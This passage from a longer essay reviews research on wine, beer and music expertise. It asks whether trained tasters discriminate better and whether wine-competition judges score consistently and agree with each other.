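Experts and novices differ more clearly when they have to organise what they taste. In an experiment by Gregg Solomon (1997), experts free to group wines as they liked tended to group them by grape variety, while non-experts grouped them by characteristics such as sweetness or fruitiness. Ballester and colleagues (2009) found no such difference when the categories were familiar to everyone. They asked experts and novices to smell 18 wines in dark glasses and sort them into white, red and rosé. Both groups recognised the reds and whites but not the rosés.

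Memory also improves, at least for wine. Hughson and Boakes (2002) found that experts recalled lists of wine words better when the words were grouped into plausible descriptions of a real wine, which suggests that they remember a description as a unit and not word by word. Parr and colleagues found that experts recognised wine-related smells better than novices did, although the two groups had the same detection thresholds for butanol. Parr's group attributed the advantage more to memory for smells than to memory for their names, so knowing more wine words probably doesn't fully explain experts' better memory.

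The most direct test of a taster's vocabulary is whether someone else can use it to identify the wine. Harry Lawless (1984) asked people to match six descriptions to six white wines. Experts got 2.6 right on average and non-experts 1.8, compared with one expected by chance. Several later studies, including those of Solomon and of Hughson and Boakes, also found that experts were better at matching. In another study, formally trained panellists matched more accurately than people with a lot of wine experience but no training. Lawless's experts still got most of their matches wrong, so even a good tasting note gives the reader only a rough idea of the wine.

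Spence and Wang conclude that most studies document changes in conceptual knowledge more clearly than gains in sensitivity to smell or taste. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* proposes how such knowledge forms. A drinker who keeps meeting vanilla, toast and baking spice together may infer a common cause, oak, and can then recognise an oaky wine faster and describe it in one word. This theory fits Ines well. Robert has noticed the same vanilla, but he has learned to connect it with good company.

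*Representation of wine and beer* (2019) is more favorable to experts. It concludes that experience in a sensory field changes both perception and thought, and makes experts quicker and more competent, though it acknowledges that results conflict in some areas. Experts can still fail badly on particular questions about a wine. *Wine psychology*, a review of research on how people perceive wine, cites a tasting in which 15 people, four of them experts, had to estimate the proportion of white grapes in seven sparkling wines served in black glasses. It gives this as one of several cases in which even experts cannot taste what wine writing suggests they should.

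Studies disagree partly because they define experts differently. Hayes and Pickering (2012) used a questionnaire to sort 331 people into 111 "wine experts" and 220 "wine consumers", while other researchers test only winemakers, teachers and professionals. In a thesis on beer, Spearot (2016) classed people as experts if they drank beer at least once a week and said they liked it, then found that the experts liked beer more than the novices did, which was true by definition. We can't learn what cultivation does from studies that define experts this loosely, because their expert groups may be full of people with conditioned preferences.

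### Training people on beer

Experimenters can avoid that problem by training ordinary drinkers themselves, and they have done this mostly with beer. Van Doorn, Watson and colleagues review 12 studies in *The influence of training and expertise on the multisensory perception of beer*. In one of the earliest, Peron and Allen (1988) recruited 40 people who drank either no beer or a single brand and who had done badly on triangle tests. Ten of them spent five minutes tasting beers, which made them better at matching beers and picking out the odd one. The other three groups of ten did not improve. One watched a video about brewing and studied the meaning of words such as "hoppy", one had both the words and the beer, and one had no training. The groups were very small, but the result fits the Gibsons' view that tasting matters more than labels.

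Chollet and Valentin (2001) gave people much more training. For an hour a week over 11 weeks, 22 people learned to identify flavours such as banana, cardboard and honey added to beer. The researchers then compared this trained group with 18 untrained people on 12 beers, served in black tumblers under red light. The two groups sorted the beers in much the same way and were equally good at matching commercial beers to descriptions. The trained group did better only with beers that had an added flavour. They noticed the lilac and metallic flavours and found them unpleasant, while the untrained group called the same beers "light" and "insipid".

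Longer training produced a similar pattern. After two years of weekly sessions, 19 trained tasters were better than 20 novices at telling the aromas of beers apart, but only for beers they already knew. In a 2007 experiment, Valentin and colleagues gave 19 people 44 hours of training. They became better than novices at identifying beers and at recognising beers they had tasted a week earlier, but again only for beers and aromas from their training. When they tasted 14 pairs of beers without seeing them, they were not significantly better than novices at saying whether the two beers were the same. In another study, 19 people on a 70-hour brewing course learned which beers were top-fermented, like ales, and which were bottom-fermented, like lagers, but they could not classify beers they had not tried.

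Van Doorn and colleagues think that training may improve people's memory for particular beers, and their ability to label what they perceive, more than perception itself. They acknowledge that many of the studies were too small to show that training has no effect. They estimate that two studies that found no difference between trained and untrained tasters needed about 50 people in each group, and neither had more than 21. The positive results have problems too. Clapperton and Piggott (1979) reported that knowledgeable panels discriminated better between beers, but they served the expert panels from black tumblers at 20 degrees and the two other panels from clear glasses or white cups at room temperature.

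If the gains are limited to familiar beers, they are not much use as a marker of cultivated taste. Robert has drunk his friends' Barolos for a year and should know them well. *The impact of expertise in olfaction*, a review of research on trained noses, separates training, meaning directed instruction, from experience, meaning passive exposure to many different smells. Van Doorn and colleagues cite a wine study by Hughson and Boakes (2009) in which exposure without formal training, which most wine lovers have had, improved people's ability to tell wines apart.

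### Are experts made or selected?

Comparing experts with novices cannot show whether training caused the difference between them, because people with a good nose may be more likely to enter the wine trade, and people who cannot smell cork taint may be more likely to leave it. Croijmans, Speed and colleagues note that wine experts are more likely than the general population to be able to taste PROP, a bitter substance that some people cannot taste for genetic reasons.

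Croijmans, Speed and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise Shapes Multimodal Imagery for Wine*, tried to separate the effects of training from those of selection. They first compared 66 wine experts with 66 novices matched for age and sex. Participants imagined scenes such as a tasting that begins with a Sauvignon Blanc, then rated from 1 to 5 how vividly they could imagine the wine's colour, smell and taste. The experts reported more vivid images of all three, but not of everyday smells, such as a shirt they had just taken off.

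The researchers then followed students at the Dutch Wine Academy, who taste an estimated 600 to 800 wines in six months. Twenty students and a control group of 37 people with little wine experience answered the questionnaire at the start of the course and six months later. The students' average rating rose from 3.50 to 3.86, while the control group's went from 3.16 to 3.08. The students already knew far more about wine at the start, and their knowledge scores did not rise significantly, so factual knowledge was apparently not enough to produce the change.

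This is good evidence that a wine course changes something, but it does not rule out selection. The students' images were already somewhat more vivid at the start. The gap was not statistically significant, but it was half a standard deviation, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Only 20 of the 32 students completed the second survey, and they may have been the ones for whom the course was working. Most importantly for the marker, the study measured how vividly people say they can imagine wine. Someone who came to love Barolo through happy evenings might also imagine it vividly without being able to tell it from another wine.

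### Musicians and pitch

The best evidence for finer discrimination comes from musicians. *Influence of musical and psychoacoustical training on pitch discrimination* (Micheyl, Delhommeau and colleagues, 2006) compared 30 classical musicians with 30 non-musicians. Listeners chose between two tones by pitch, and the procedure adjusted the difference until it was near the smallest one each listener could reliably hear. At first the non-musicians needed a difference more than six times as large as the musicians did. After two hours of practice they still needed one about four times as large, while the musicians hardly improved, presumably because they were already close to the limit of human hearing.

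The researchers then gave eight other non-musicians 14 hours of practice on the same task. Their thresholds reached the musicians' level after four to eight hours. This suggests that many people without musical talent or training can hear pitch well enough to match musicians, and that much of the gap in the first experiment came from practice. It also makes a fine sense of pitch a weak marker of musical taste, because a week of listening exercises can produce the same threshold as a year at a conservatoire without teaching anything about music.

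Musicians may also be born different from other people. Croijmans and colleagues cite a genetic study that found musical expertise to be strongly heritable. Eight volunteers caught up on one task, but that does not refute this, because few people could match a violinist on everything a violinist can hear.

Scientists have long disagreed about where in the hearing system the musicians' advantage arises. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up the *frequency-following response*, electrical activity that follows the vibrations of a sound and comes largely from early stages of hearing, below the cerebral cortex. Several small studies had found this response to be stronger or more accurate in musicians, which suggested that playing an instrument sharpens this early signal. Whiteford, Baltzell and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Large-scale multi-site study shows no association between musical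 training and early auditory neural sound encoding*, a preregistered study of more than 260 people at several universities.

They did not replicate any of the main earlier findings. Musical training was not related to how strongly the response encoded the syllable "da" against a background of voices. Neither years of training nor starting age was related to how well the response followed a speech sound with a changing pitch. The result is compatible with Micheyl and colleagues, since musicians may hear small differences in pitch better because they attend to, remember and compare sounds better at later stages. But it makes it less likely that musicians' advantage comes from a cleaner early signal. A null result for one kind of response cannot exclude changes elsewhere in the brain.

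Similar research on wine also calls for caution. One brain-imaging study compared seven sommeliers with seven ordinary drinkers and found more activity in the sommeliers in an area involved in working memory. Its groups were even smaller than those in many of the music studies that failed to replicate. Spence and Wang also point out that people in such studies lie on their backs while a tube delivers two millilitres of wine at a time.

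### What untrained listeners learn

Most people hear thousands of hours of music without ever having a lesson. *Are we "experienced listeners"?* (Bigand and Poulin-Charronnat, 2006) reviews what they learn from this exposure. Untrained listeners performed much like trained musicians on tasks such as hearing how a variation relates to its theme, sensing where music becomes tense or relaxed, expecting the next chord and learning a new system of composition. In one set of experiments, people grouped 27 short pieces by the emotion they conveyed, and the musicians' groupings closely resembled those of the non-musicians.

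The results differ from Micheyl's mostly because the tests required different skills. Musicians have to tune their instruments and correct slightly flat notes, so years of practice give them a finer sense of pitch. Following a song requires knowing how its harmony usually moves, which people can learn through exposure alone. Bigand and Poulin-Charronnat's conclusion applies to music familiar in the listener's culture and does not mean that lessons are useless.

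Their review makes it harder to find the comparison group that a marker needs. If ordinary exposure already teaches people most of what a test requires, people with a conditioned preference will often pass it too. Someone who likes a pop song only because it played at every party one summer may still understand its harmony very well.

### Hearing a difference without preferring either side

To Western listeners, two notes whose frequencies are in the ratio 3 to 2 sound pleasant together, or *consonant*, while two notes a semitone apart, like neighbouring keys on a piano, sound harsh, or *dissonant*. Many scholars long believed that the preference for consonance was built into human hearing. McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*. They studied the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian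 lowlands who have had little contact with Western music and whose own music does not use harmony.

The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant, and did the same for sung harmonies. People in a Bolivian town and city preferred consonance, and people in the United States preferred it more strongly. The Tsimane' told sounds apart about as well as Western listeners did and reacted like Westerners to familiar sounds such as laughter, so poor hearing or confusion about the task doesn't explain their ratings. They also disliked *roughness*, the rapid fluttering heard when two frequencies are very close together. The researchers concluded that the preference for consonance comes largely from exposure to music with harmony.

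Bowling, Hoeschele and colleagues replied in *The Nature and Nurture of Musical Consonance* (2017) that biology may still contribute to the preference even if one society lacks it. Their objection has some force, because an innate tendency can still need experience to develop. The Tsimane' dislike of roughness also suggests that part of the reaction to harsh chords does not depend on Western music. A later study by McPherson and colleagues (2020) partly supports both sides. Like Westerners, the Tsimane' were more likely to mistake two notes for a single sound when the notes' frequencies formed a simple ratio, but they did not prefer such combinations.

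Cousineau, McDermott and Peretz (2012) found that people with congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty in perceiving melody, did not prefer consonant chords either, though they disliked roughness as much as other people. Unlike the Tsimane', they were poor at hearing whether the frequencies in a sound fitted a single harmonic series, as the frequencies of one sung note do. Listeners may need to hear this property before they can come to prefer it, but the Tsimane' results show that hearing it is not enough to produce the preference.

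Training can also change how unpleasant a chord sounds. McLachlan, Marco and colleagues (2013), in *Consonance and pitch*, found that people rated chords as more dissonant when they had more trouble matching the pitches, and that they had less trouble with familiar chords or if they had musical training. They then trained non-musicians to match the pitches of a random selection of two-note chords. After ten sessions, the participants rated the chords they had learned as less dissonant than those they had not, regardless of tuning. The researchers argue that a chord sounds unpleasant when the brain does not recognise it and so cannot work out its pitches properly.

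On this account, learning to hear a chord properly makes it less harsh, which is close to how Ines would describe learning to like tannin. But participants also heard the chords repeatedly over the ten matching sessions, and familiarity alone might have made them more pleasant. To test this, an experimenter could have another group hear the chords equally often while doing an unrelated task. If that group's ratings improved by the same amount, better pitch perception would not explain the improvement.

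The theory probably also explains only part of consonance. Harrison and Pearce (2020), in *Simultaneous consonance in music perception and composition*, reanalysed ratings from more than 500 people and concluded that consonance depends on how much the notes interfere with one another, how closely they resemble a single harmonic sound, and how familiar the chord is in the listener's culture. McLachlan's training could have made a chord more familiar, but it could not have changed the physical interference between its notes.

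### What a fine palate is evidence for

Wine professionals deliberately separate discrimination from liking. Smith calls liking a distraction during a tasting and says that professionals have to assess quality, through properties such as balance and harmony, rather than their own preference. He writes that beginners who dislike a young Barolo are often reacting to how the tannins feel in their mouths. Once they learn what causes that feeling and pay attention to whether the tannins are coarse or fine, they begin to notice the wine's structure, even if they enjoy it no more than before.

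If Robert can tell two Barolos apart without seeing the labels, he has probably paid some attention to how they taste. That is evidence against the idea that he cares only about the name, but much weaker evidence that his taste is cultivated rather than merely habitual. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 in 100 people with cultivated taste could pass such a test on wines they often drink, along with 70 in 100 people who like those wines from habit and 35 in 100 who like them for their prestige. If cultivated taste and prestige were equally likely explanations beforehand, a pass would raise the probability of cultivated taste to 70 per cent. If the choice were between cultivated taste and habit, again at even odds, a pass would raise it only to 53 per cent. The beer studies suggest that familiarity does help people to pass.

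An examiner could make the test harder for habitual drinkers by using unfamiliar wines and asking about differences that affect quality, such as a fault at low concentration. A pass would then be more informative, but a failure would still be hard to interpret, because people with 70 hours of training on beer also failed to apply what they had learned to new beers. Ines might be ordinary with Riesling and still be an excellent judge of Nebbiolo.

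Fine discrimination can even make conditioning easier. Robert could not have come to like the smell of vanilla if he had been unable to smell it, and the more he notices in a glass, the more he can associate with pleasant memories. Similarly, a reader who has learned to recognise AI-written prose may come to like or dislike it simply because an AI wrote it, whether or not it is well written.

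## Do expert judges repeat their own verdicts and agree with each other?

Someone can have a fine palate and still be a poor judge if they give the same wine a gold medal in the morning and nothing in the afternoon. Wine competitions are a good place to check for this, because professionals there score dozens of wines a day without seeing the labels, and an organiser can easily serve the same wine again without telling them. Many experienced judges have scored such repeats inconsistently, though how inconsistently depends on what counts as the same verdict.

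### Three glasses from one bottle

The four judges' scores used earlier to illustrate the CWS index come from Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owns a small winery in northern California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, he began studying competitions because his wines won at some and got nothing at others.

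Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analysed tests of between 65 and 70 judges a year at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines in one series, which included blind replicates in sets of three glasses. The three glasses came from the same bottle, so a bad cork could not explain differences in a judge's scores for them.

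About 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal band. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave the same wine a Bronze from one glass and a Gold from another, or varied even more. The rest fell in between. J3 in the earlier table had a typical error of 4 points. If errors follow a normal curve, the highest and lowest of three scores such a judge gives the same wine will be about 6.8 points apart on average. Pucilowski, who ran the State Fair competition for 26 years, puts final scores there between 80 and 100 in *Observations on Judging & Tasting Wines for 40+ Years* (2019), so 6.8 points is about a third of the range.

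Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Faults such as cork taint may be easier to recognise than excellence. But the lowest category, no award, also has no lower limit, so a judge who finds a wine dull the first time and disgusting the second appears perfectly consistent.

Hodgson also ran an analysis of variance on the panels. In 30 of 65 panels, only the wine had a detectable effect on the scores. In the other 35, something else did too, and one harsh judge or two judges with opposite tastes could be enough to produce that effect. Those 35 panels may still have told good wines from bad ones.

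Hodgson compared the consistency of 26 judges in 2005 and 2006 and found a correlation of −0.01 between the two years. Judges who were consistent one year were no more likely than the others to be consistent the next, so inviting back the best performers would not have improved the panels. With only 26 judges, though, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4. The measurements were also rough. If each judge's inconsistency was estimated from four wines poured three times, as in the earlier table, the estimate would typically be off by about a quarter, which would hide some of any real difference between judges.

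Pucilowski came to a similar view from experience. After eight to ten years of testing, he tells new judges that "you are NOT that consistent", and says the same of himself. The State Fair once required judges to pass an exam that tested consistency, but has since dropped it.

### A test that luck can pass

Hodgson and Cao (2014), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, turned the repeats into a pass-or-fail test, which an expert should pass by giving similar awards to identical wines. The awards run from No Award through Bronze and Silver to Gold, and the test is stricter or more lenient depending on how many neighbouring awards count as similar. For each version, they calculated how likely a judge would be to pass by chance.

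Suppose a judge picks one of the four awards at random for each glass, with equal probability. The three glasses of one wine can then receive 64 combinations of awards. In 4 of them (6 per cent) all three awards are the same, and in 22 (34 per cent) they are the same or span two neighbouring awards. If the flight contains four repeated wines, this judge has a 1.4 per cent chance of passing the lenient version on all four.

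When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to a major competition, few judges passed. Many of those who failed had extensive professional experience in the wine industry, so Hodgson and Cao questioned whether experts can judge consistently in competitions.

A judge can also always pass the lenient version, without skill or luck, by awarding only Bronze and Silver. Pucilowski says this is how to spot a poor judge, because someone who never gives a Gold or rejects a wine can never be far from the rest of the panel. Accrediting judges on consistency alone would reward this caution, which the CWS index penalises.

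If Ines took the State Fair test and failed, an observer should barely change their view of whether her taste is cultivated. Suppose that 10 in 100 people with cultivated taste keep every repeated wine within one medal band, as in Hodgson's study, and that 2 in 100 people who like wine for its prestige do so. The second figure is invented, because Hodgson tested only judges. If the observer starts at 50 per cent, a failure lowers the probability that her taste is cultivated to 48 per cent, while a pass would raise it to 83 per cent.

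### Better results from Australia

Judges in Australia did rather better. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, collected scores over 15 years from 571 people on a course for future wine-show judges. Three-quarters were winemakers, and the rest were wine traders, researchers and journalists. Participants scored wines out of 20 for overall quality, knowing that the course was testing them but not which wines would appear twice.

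Two-thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant correlation between their first and second scores for red wines, and half did for whites. Most tasters also gave the same wine similar scores both times, and the share of wines that a taster put in the same quality category both times was moderate to very high. Most used a wide range of scores, so their consistency did not come from giving every wine nearly the same mark.

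Whether a taster passes the significance test depends partly on the number of repeated wines. With 10, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant, but with 40 it needs only 0.31. Some of those who failed on white wines may therefore have been moderately consistent. Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters did better on reds because they judged quality partly by looking at the depth of colour, which tends to go with flavour in red wine.

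The Australian and Californian results are hard to compare. Hodgson counted a judge as inconsistent if their scores ever strayed outside a medal band, even if they were steady on three wines out of four. The Australian results are correlations, which a single lapse affects less. The Australian tasters were also on a course that promised to assess them, which probably made them concentrate.

Gawel and Godden found no systematic change in performance over the 15 years. This is weak evidence on whether judges improve with practice, because the course took in new people each time. The Australian Wine Research Institute's *Advanced Wine Assessment Course* notes (2022) warn participants that their results reflect only four days and that a judge's performance is likely to vary between occasions. Hodgson's correlation of −0.01 is an extreme case of this variation.

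### Gold in one competition, nothing in the next

If judges are noisy, different competitions should disagree about the same wine. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) examined more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 that had entered more than three competitions, 47 per cent won at least one gold medal, but 84 per cent of those wines also won no award in at least one other competition. Hodgson concluded that winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning gold at another.

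These percentages need a baseline, because each wine had at least four chances to win or lose. If competitions awarded gold medals at random to 12 per cent of entries, a wine that entered five of them would have a 47 per cent chance of winning at least one. Luck could therefore produce about the observed 47 per cent, but this does not prove that it did. The independence of results across competitions is stronger evidence, since a wine that really stood out should have kept winning.

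In the Los Angeles Times, Hodgson suggested that wineries might send different samples to different competitions, though he clearly suspected the judges. Joe Roberts, a wine blogger and educator, objected that the study pooled well-run competitions with bad ones, so a meaningful gold from a good contest would look random. The wine critic Tim Atkin asked whether all the shows had performed equally badly. Both points are reasonable, because an analysis of all 13 competitions together could miss close agreement between two of them.

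### Scores as draws, medals as cut-offs

Jeffrey Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, argues that a score is closer to one draw from the range of scores the same judge might have given than to a fixed fact about the wine, and that analysts should treat it that way. Some judges have wider ranges than others, and a single judge may be consistent on one wine and erratic on the next.

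Hiding the label removes only some causes of inconsistency. Judges may rate the same wine differently depending on where it comes in the series, what they drank just before it or how long it has stood in the glass. Bodington points out that air and temperature can also change the wine, so even two glasses from the same bottle may differ by the time a judge reaches them. Some of what Hodgson counted as inconsistency could therefore be an accurate response to a small difference in the wine.

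Medals add another kind of noise because competitions award them at fixed scores. Under the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (*OIV*), which many competitions follow, the cut-offs were 80 points for Bronze, 85 for Silver and 90 for Gold. Bodington and a colleague found that unusually many of 8,400 ratings under this system fell just below the cut-offs. Judges who give 89 have probably decided that a wine is not quite a Gold and then chosen a number to match. If three judges do this and a fourth gives 92, the average is 89.75 and the wine misses Gold.

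De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, measured how much such cut-offs matter, using scores from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin, a French competition where juries of five judged 124 dry white wines and 340 dry reds. For each jury, they calculated the smallest gap between two wines' average scores that is unlikely to be due to chance. This gap averaged about 2 points and ranged from 1.4 to 2.7. A jury that gives one wine 89 and another 90 has therefore not shown that the second is better, although only one of them may win a medal.

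A gap of 2 points implies an error of roughly 0.7 points in each wine's average. With that error, a wine that would average 89.5 over many juries has about a one in four chance of reaching 90 with a single jury, and a wine that would average 90.5 has about the same chance of scoring below 90.

De Nicolò and Dubois then rescaled the scores to correct for how harsh or generous each judge and jury was. If the top quarter of the white wines won medals, the rescaling would move 8 of the 31 medals to other wines. But this method assumes that each jury received wines of similar quality, so it would penalise the wines of a jury that really did get the best bottles.

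Competitions also award different medals for the same score. A wine with 90 points wins Gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but only Silver at the International Wine Challenge in Britain. Mundus Vini gives medals to about 30 per cent of entries, while the Decanter World Wine Awards, also in Britain, give them to 82 per cent. Two juries with identical opinions could therefore award a wine different medals, which may explain some of the disagreement between Hodgson's 13 competitions. The OIV rules also leave out any score more than seven points from the jury's average, which can make a jury look more united than it was.

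### How wine compares with other fields

*Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) compared earlier studies of wine judges with studies of experts in six other fields. Wine judges' agreement with their own verdicts averaged 0.50, far below the other fields' averages of 0.70 to 0.91. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.34, just below the other fields' averages of 0.37 to 0.75.

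Ashton's figures can go into the earlier formulas for shared taste, private taste and noise. Only one of the wine studies measured both stability and agreement in the same judges, and its results differ from the averages.

| Figures used | Stability | Agreement | Shared taste | Private taste | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over all wine studies | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| The one study with both measures | 0.73 | 0.41 | 41% | 32% | 27% |

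The averages imply that three-quarters of the variation not shared between judges is noise, leaving little lasting personal preference. In the single study, such preference accounts for more than half of that variation. Ashton warns against comparing averages from different sets of studies, and here the stability and agreement studies used different judges, wines and scales, so the gap between their averages may reflect those differences more than taste. The single study avoids this problem, but it is only one study, and its judges repeated their own verdicts unusually well.

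Dividing agreement by stability estimates how closely judges would agree if each were perfectly consistent. The result is 0.68 for the averages and 0.56 for the single study, so the two rows are closer on this measure. Judges' inconsistency therefore hides a good deal of agreement, but even perfectly consistent judges would still differ about many wines.

More recent figures from California are a little higher. Bodington reports that correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 State Fair mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.7. His earlier paper, *Rate the Raters* (2021), compared 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with those of others, but about 10 per cent gave ratings that he could not distinguish from random ones. Like the ranking model of Lee and colleagues, that test can misclassify a judge with steady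 but eccentric preferences as one who guesses. A competition could use blind replicates to tell the two apart, and might then drop only the guesser.

### The judges' defence

Organisers and critics have objected to this. Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest, dismissed the idea that medals are a matter of chance as "hogwash". Defenders of wine judging usually make one of four more specific arguments.

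One is that competitions rely on panels, and that a panel is much steadier than any of its members. This is true in principle. If single judges correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of n judges should correlate at:

panel correlation = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If individual judges' scores correlate at 0.34, Ashton's figure, the average scores of two panels of four should correlate at 0.67. Gawel and Godden found that combining the scores of three tasters improved consistency for red wines, though less clearly for whites.

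But panels also decided the medals at the 13 competitions, and those medals still looked independent. If two competitions each gave gold to their top 12 per cent and their panels correlated at 0.67, a wine that won gold at one should have nearly an even chance of gold at the other, about four times the chance of an ordinary entry. Hodgson found nothing like that. The competitions' different rules may explain part of the difference, and wines that enter many contests may be too alike in quality to separate.

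Panels may also lose much of their advantage by discussing their scores, because averaging cancels errors only if the judges make them independently. In Pucilowski's procedure at the State Fair, judges first scored in silence, then read out their scores and could revise them. He encouraged revision and thought that never changing a score was worse than changing it whenever asked. If a confident judge persuades the other three, all four scores contain that judge's error. Correlations between scores from such a panel are evidence of agreement only if the scores were recorded before the discussion.

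Another defence is fatigue. Pucilowski says that State Fair flights usually had no more than 15 wines, and a conference outline (Pucilowski, 2019) gives 10 to 12 as normal. Hodgson's flights of 30 were at least twice as long, and someone who has just tasted 25 tannic reds may well judge the next one badly. Ines might judge six glasses very well at home and still be unreliable by the thirtieth at a fair. But State Fair judges averaged about 75 wines a day, and the Australian Wine Research Institute tells its students to expect 100 to 200 at a show. If long sessions impair judges' palates, they do so at real competitions too, so fatigue is a better defence of the judges' ability than of the medals' reliability.

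If fatigue makes judges inconsistent, their scores for repeated wines should differ more towards the end of a flight, which an organiser could check. The Australian course ends with brackets of 32 wines, and Gawel and Godden's tasters were moderately to highly consistent even though their repeated wines were also in large flights. A long flight alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Californian results.

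Some defenders say that middling wines are hard to rank. This explains a lot of the low correlations. A judge with a typical error of 4 points will have a stability of 0.80 if the wines' true quality has a standard deviation of 8 points. The same judge's stability will be 0.50 if the standard deviation is 4 points, and 0.20 if it is 2. De Nicolò and Dubois's 2-point gap also supports this defence, since many wines in the middle of a competition lie closer together than that.

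Similarity among the wines cannot explain all of the inconsistency. Hodgson's judges did not have to rank the three glasses from one bottle, only to score them alike, and an error measured in points does not grow because the other wines in the flight are similar. A judge who gives the same wine Bronze and then Gold has made a large error regardless of the other wines.

Atkin complained that nobody had said how expert the failing judges were, and he doubted that they were the leading names of American wine. Hodgson and Cao's finding that many of them had vast experience partly answers him, as does the fact that most of the Australian tasters made wine for a living. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, was not surprised by the results. She told the Los Angeles Times that competition judges lack the training in sensory perception that would make their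 evaluations repeatable. That is a plausible explanation for why experienced judges failed, though the beer experiments suggest that even formal training may not carry over to unfamiliar drinks.

### What agreement is evidence for

Judges still agree to some extent despite this noise. This is encouraging in fields with known answers, where Ashton (1985) found that agreement between judges tracks their accuracy, as it did among the golfers and arithmetic students.

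The reason is simple if each judge's verdict consists of the truth plus an independent error. Two judges then have only the truth in common, and the correlation between them is the product of their accuracies:

agreement = accuracy of judge A × accuracy of judge B

If agreement between two equally good judges is 0.34, each judge's scores must correlate at about 0.58 with the right answers. An analyst could therefore estimate the judges' accuracy without knowing the right answers.

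The calculation fails if anything besides the truth influences both judges' scores. Suppose both judges took a course that taught them to reward the smell of new oak, and that this habit accounts for 25 per cent of the variation in each judge's scores, while quality, which we assume is unrelated to oak, accounts for 9 per cent. Their agreement is again 0.34, but each judge's accuracy is now only 0.30. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the judges share such a habit.

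Harry Lawless, who ran the experiment on matching descriptions to six white wines, worked with colleagues to compare panels of experienced tasters with ordinary consumers. The experienced panels correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.77, but with the consumers at only 0.33 to 0.46. These figures are for whole panels, so they are naturally higher than Ashton's figures for pairs of judges. Experienced tasters may notice qualities that consumers miss, or they may have learned from the same teachers what they ought to like. The results fit both explanations equally well.

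Wine judges learn from one another. Early in the Australian course, according to its notes, participants attend "palate alignment" tastings with invited guest judges. They taste wines that won gold, silver, bronze or no medal at recent shows. The guest judges explain the awards, and participants can compare scores and make "any necessary adjustments" to their own judging. According to the notes, a group of judges will develop a shared concept of quality over time, and many Australian tasters have something of an "Australian palate".

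The course also teaches people to recognise common faults, tells them which smells they are insensitive to and urges them to question their prejudices about style. It therefore trains perception and passes on a standard at the same time, so when its graduates agree, we cannot tell from their agreement how much each contributed. The same doubt applies when professional writers agree about the quality of AI-written prose, since many of them have been through similar workshops and read the same admired authors.

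Panels also put some pressure on dissenters. Pucilowski asks a judge who dislikes the style of a well-made wine to go along with the others, and says he won't invite back judges who refuse ever to change a score. His reason is fair, since consumers like different styles and a winery shouldn't suffer for one judge's preferences. But a competition that selects judges this way will gradually end up with judges who agree with each other, whether or not they perceive more than the ones who left.

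### Judges from separate traditions

An experimenter trying to separate shared perception from shared schooling would need judges who learned in traditions that had little contact with each other. One group might be Australian show judges, and the other Georgian winemakers who grew up with wine fermented in buried clay jars. Each judge would score the same wines alone, without seeing labels, and each wine would appear several times. The repeats would show how noisy each group's scores are. Without them, a low correlation between the groups might only mean that one group was tired and scored inconsistently.

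If agreement comes from schooling, it should be high within each group of judges and low between groups. If the judges perceive the same qualities, agreement between groups should be nearly as high as agreement within them, after allowing for noise. Hume expected the manners of each judge's country to cause some remaining difference, so the groups need not match perfectly.

High agreement between the groups could still come from likes and dislikes that people share without training. Most people enjoy some sweetness, and even the Tsimane', who were indifferent to dissonant chords, disliked rough sounds. The experiment therefore also needs untrained drinkers from both countries. If they agree across borders as much as the experts do, the experts' agreement is not evidence of cultivated taste.

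| Source of the judges' agreement | Trained judges, same tradition | Trained judges, different traditions | Untrained drinkers, different traditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the same qualities through training | High | Nearly as high | Low |
| Shared schooling | High | Low | Low |
| Likes and dislikes common to most people | High | High | High |

The closest thing to this test so far is a competition organiser's claim. *More Evidence that Tasting Expertise is Real* (Food and Wine Aesthetics, 2020) reports that the organiser, Wolf, gave the same wines to different juries and found that they received the same scores whatever the judges' age, gender or nationality. Wolf credits the OIV scoring method used in his competitions, in which judges take one wine at a time and add up marks for a list of specific attributes. That explanation weakens the case for shared perception, because judges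 from different countries who use the same score sheet have all learned from it which attributes count and how much.

Independent traditions are also becoming rare in wine, as winemakers travel, hire the same consultants and sell to the same importers. An experimenter who can't find them could still compare judges who share different amounts of schooling, for example those from the same course, from different courses in one country and from different countries. If agreement falls steadily as shared schooling decreases, schooling is probably producing much of the agreement. If it hardly falls, and untrained drinkers agree much less, the judges are more likely to be tasting the same thing.

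## Do colour, labels and reputations sway experts?

Judges from separate traditions could still agree for a bad reason if they all react to something other than the flavour, such as the wine's colour or the name on the bottle. These extrinsic cues do sway experts, and sometimes seem to sway them more than beginners. But relying on a cue doesn't prove that an expert's taste is conditioned, because some cues carry real information and experts have learned which ones.

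### Red dye in a white wine

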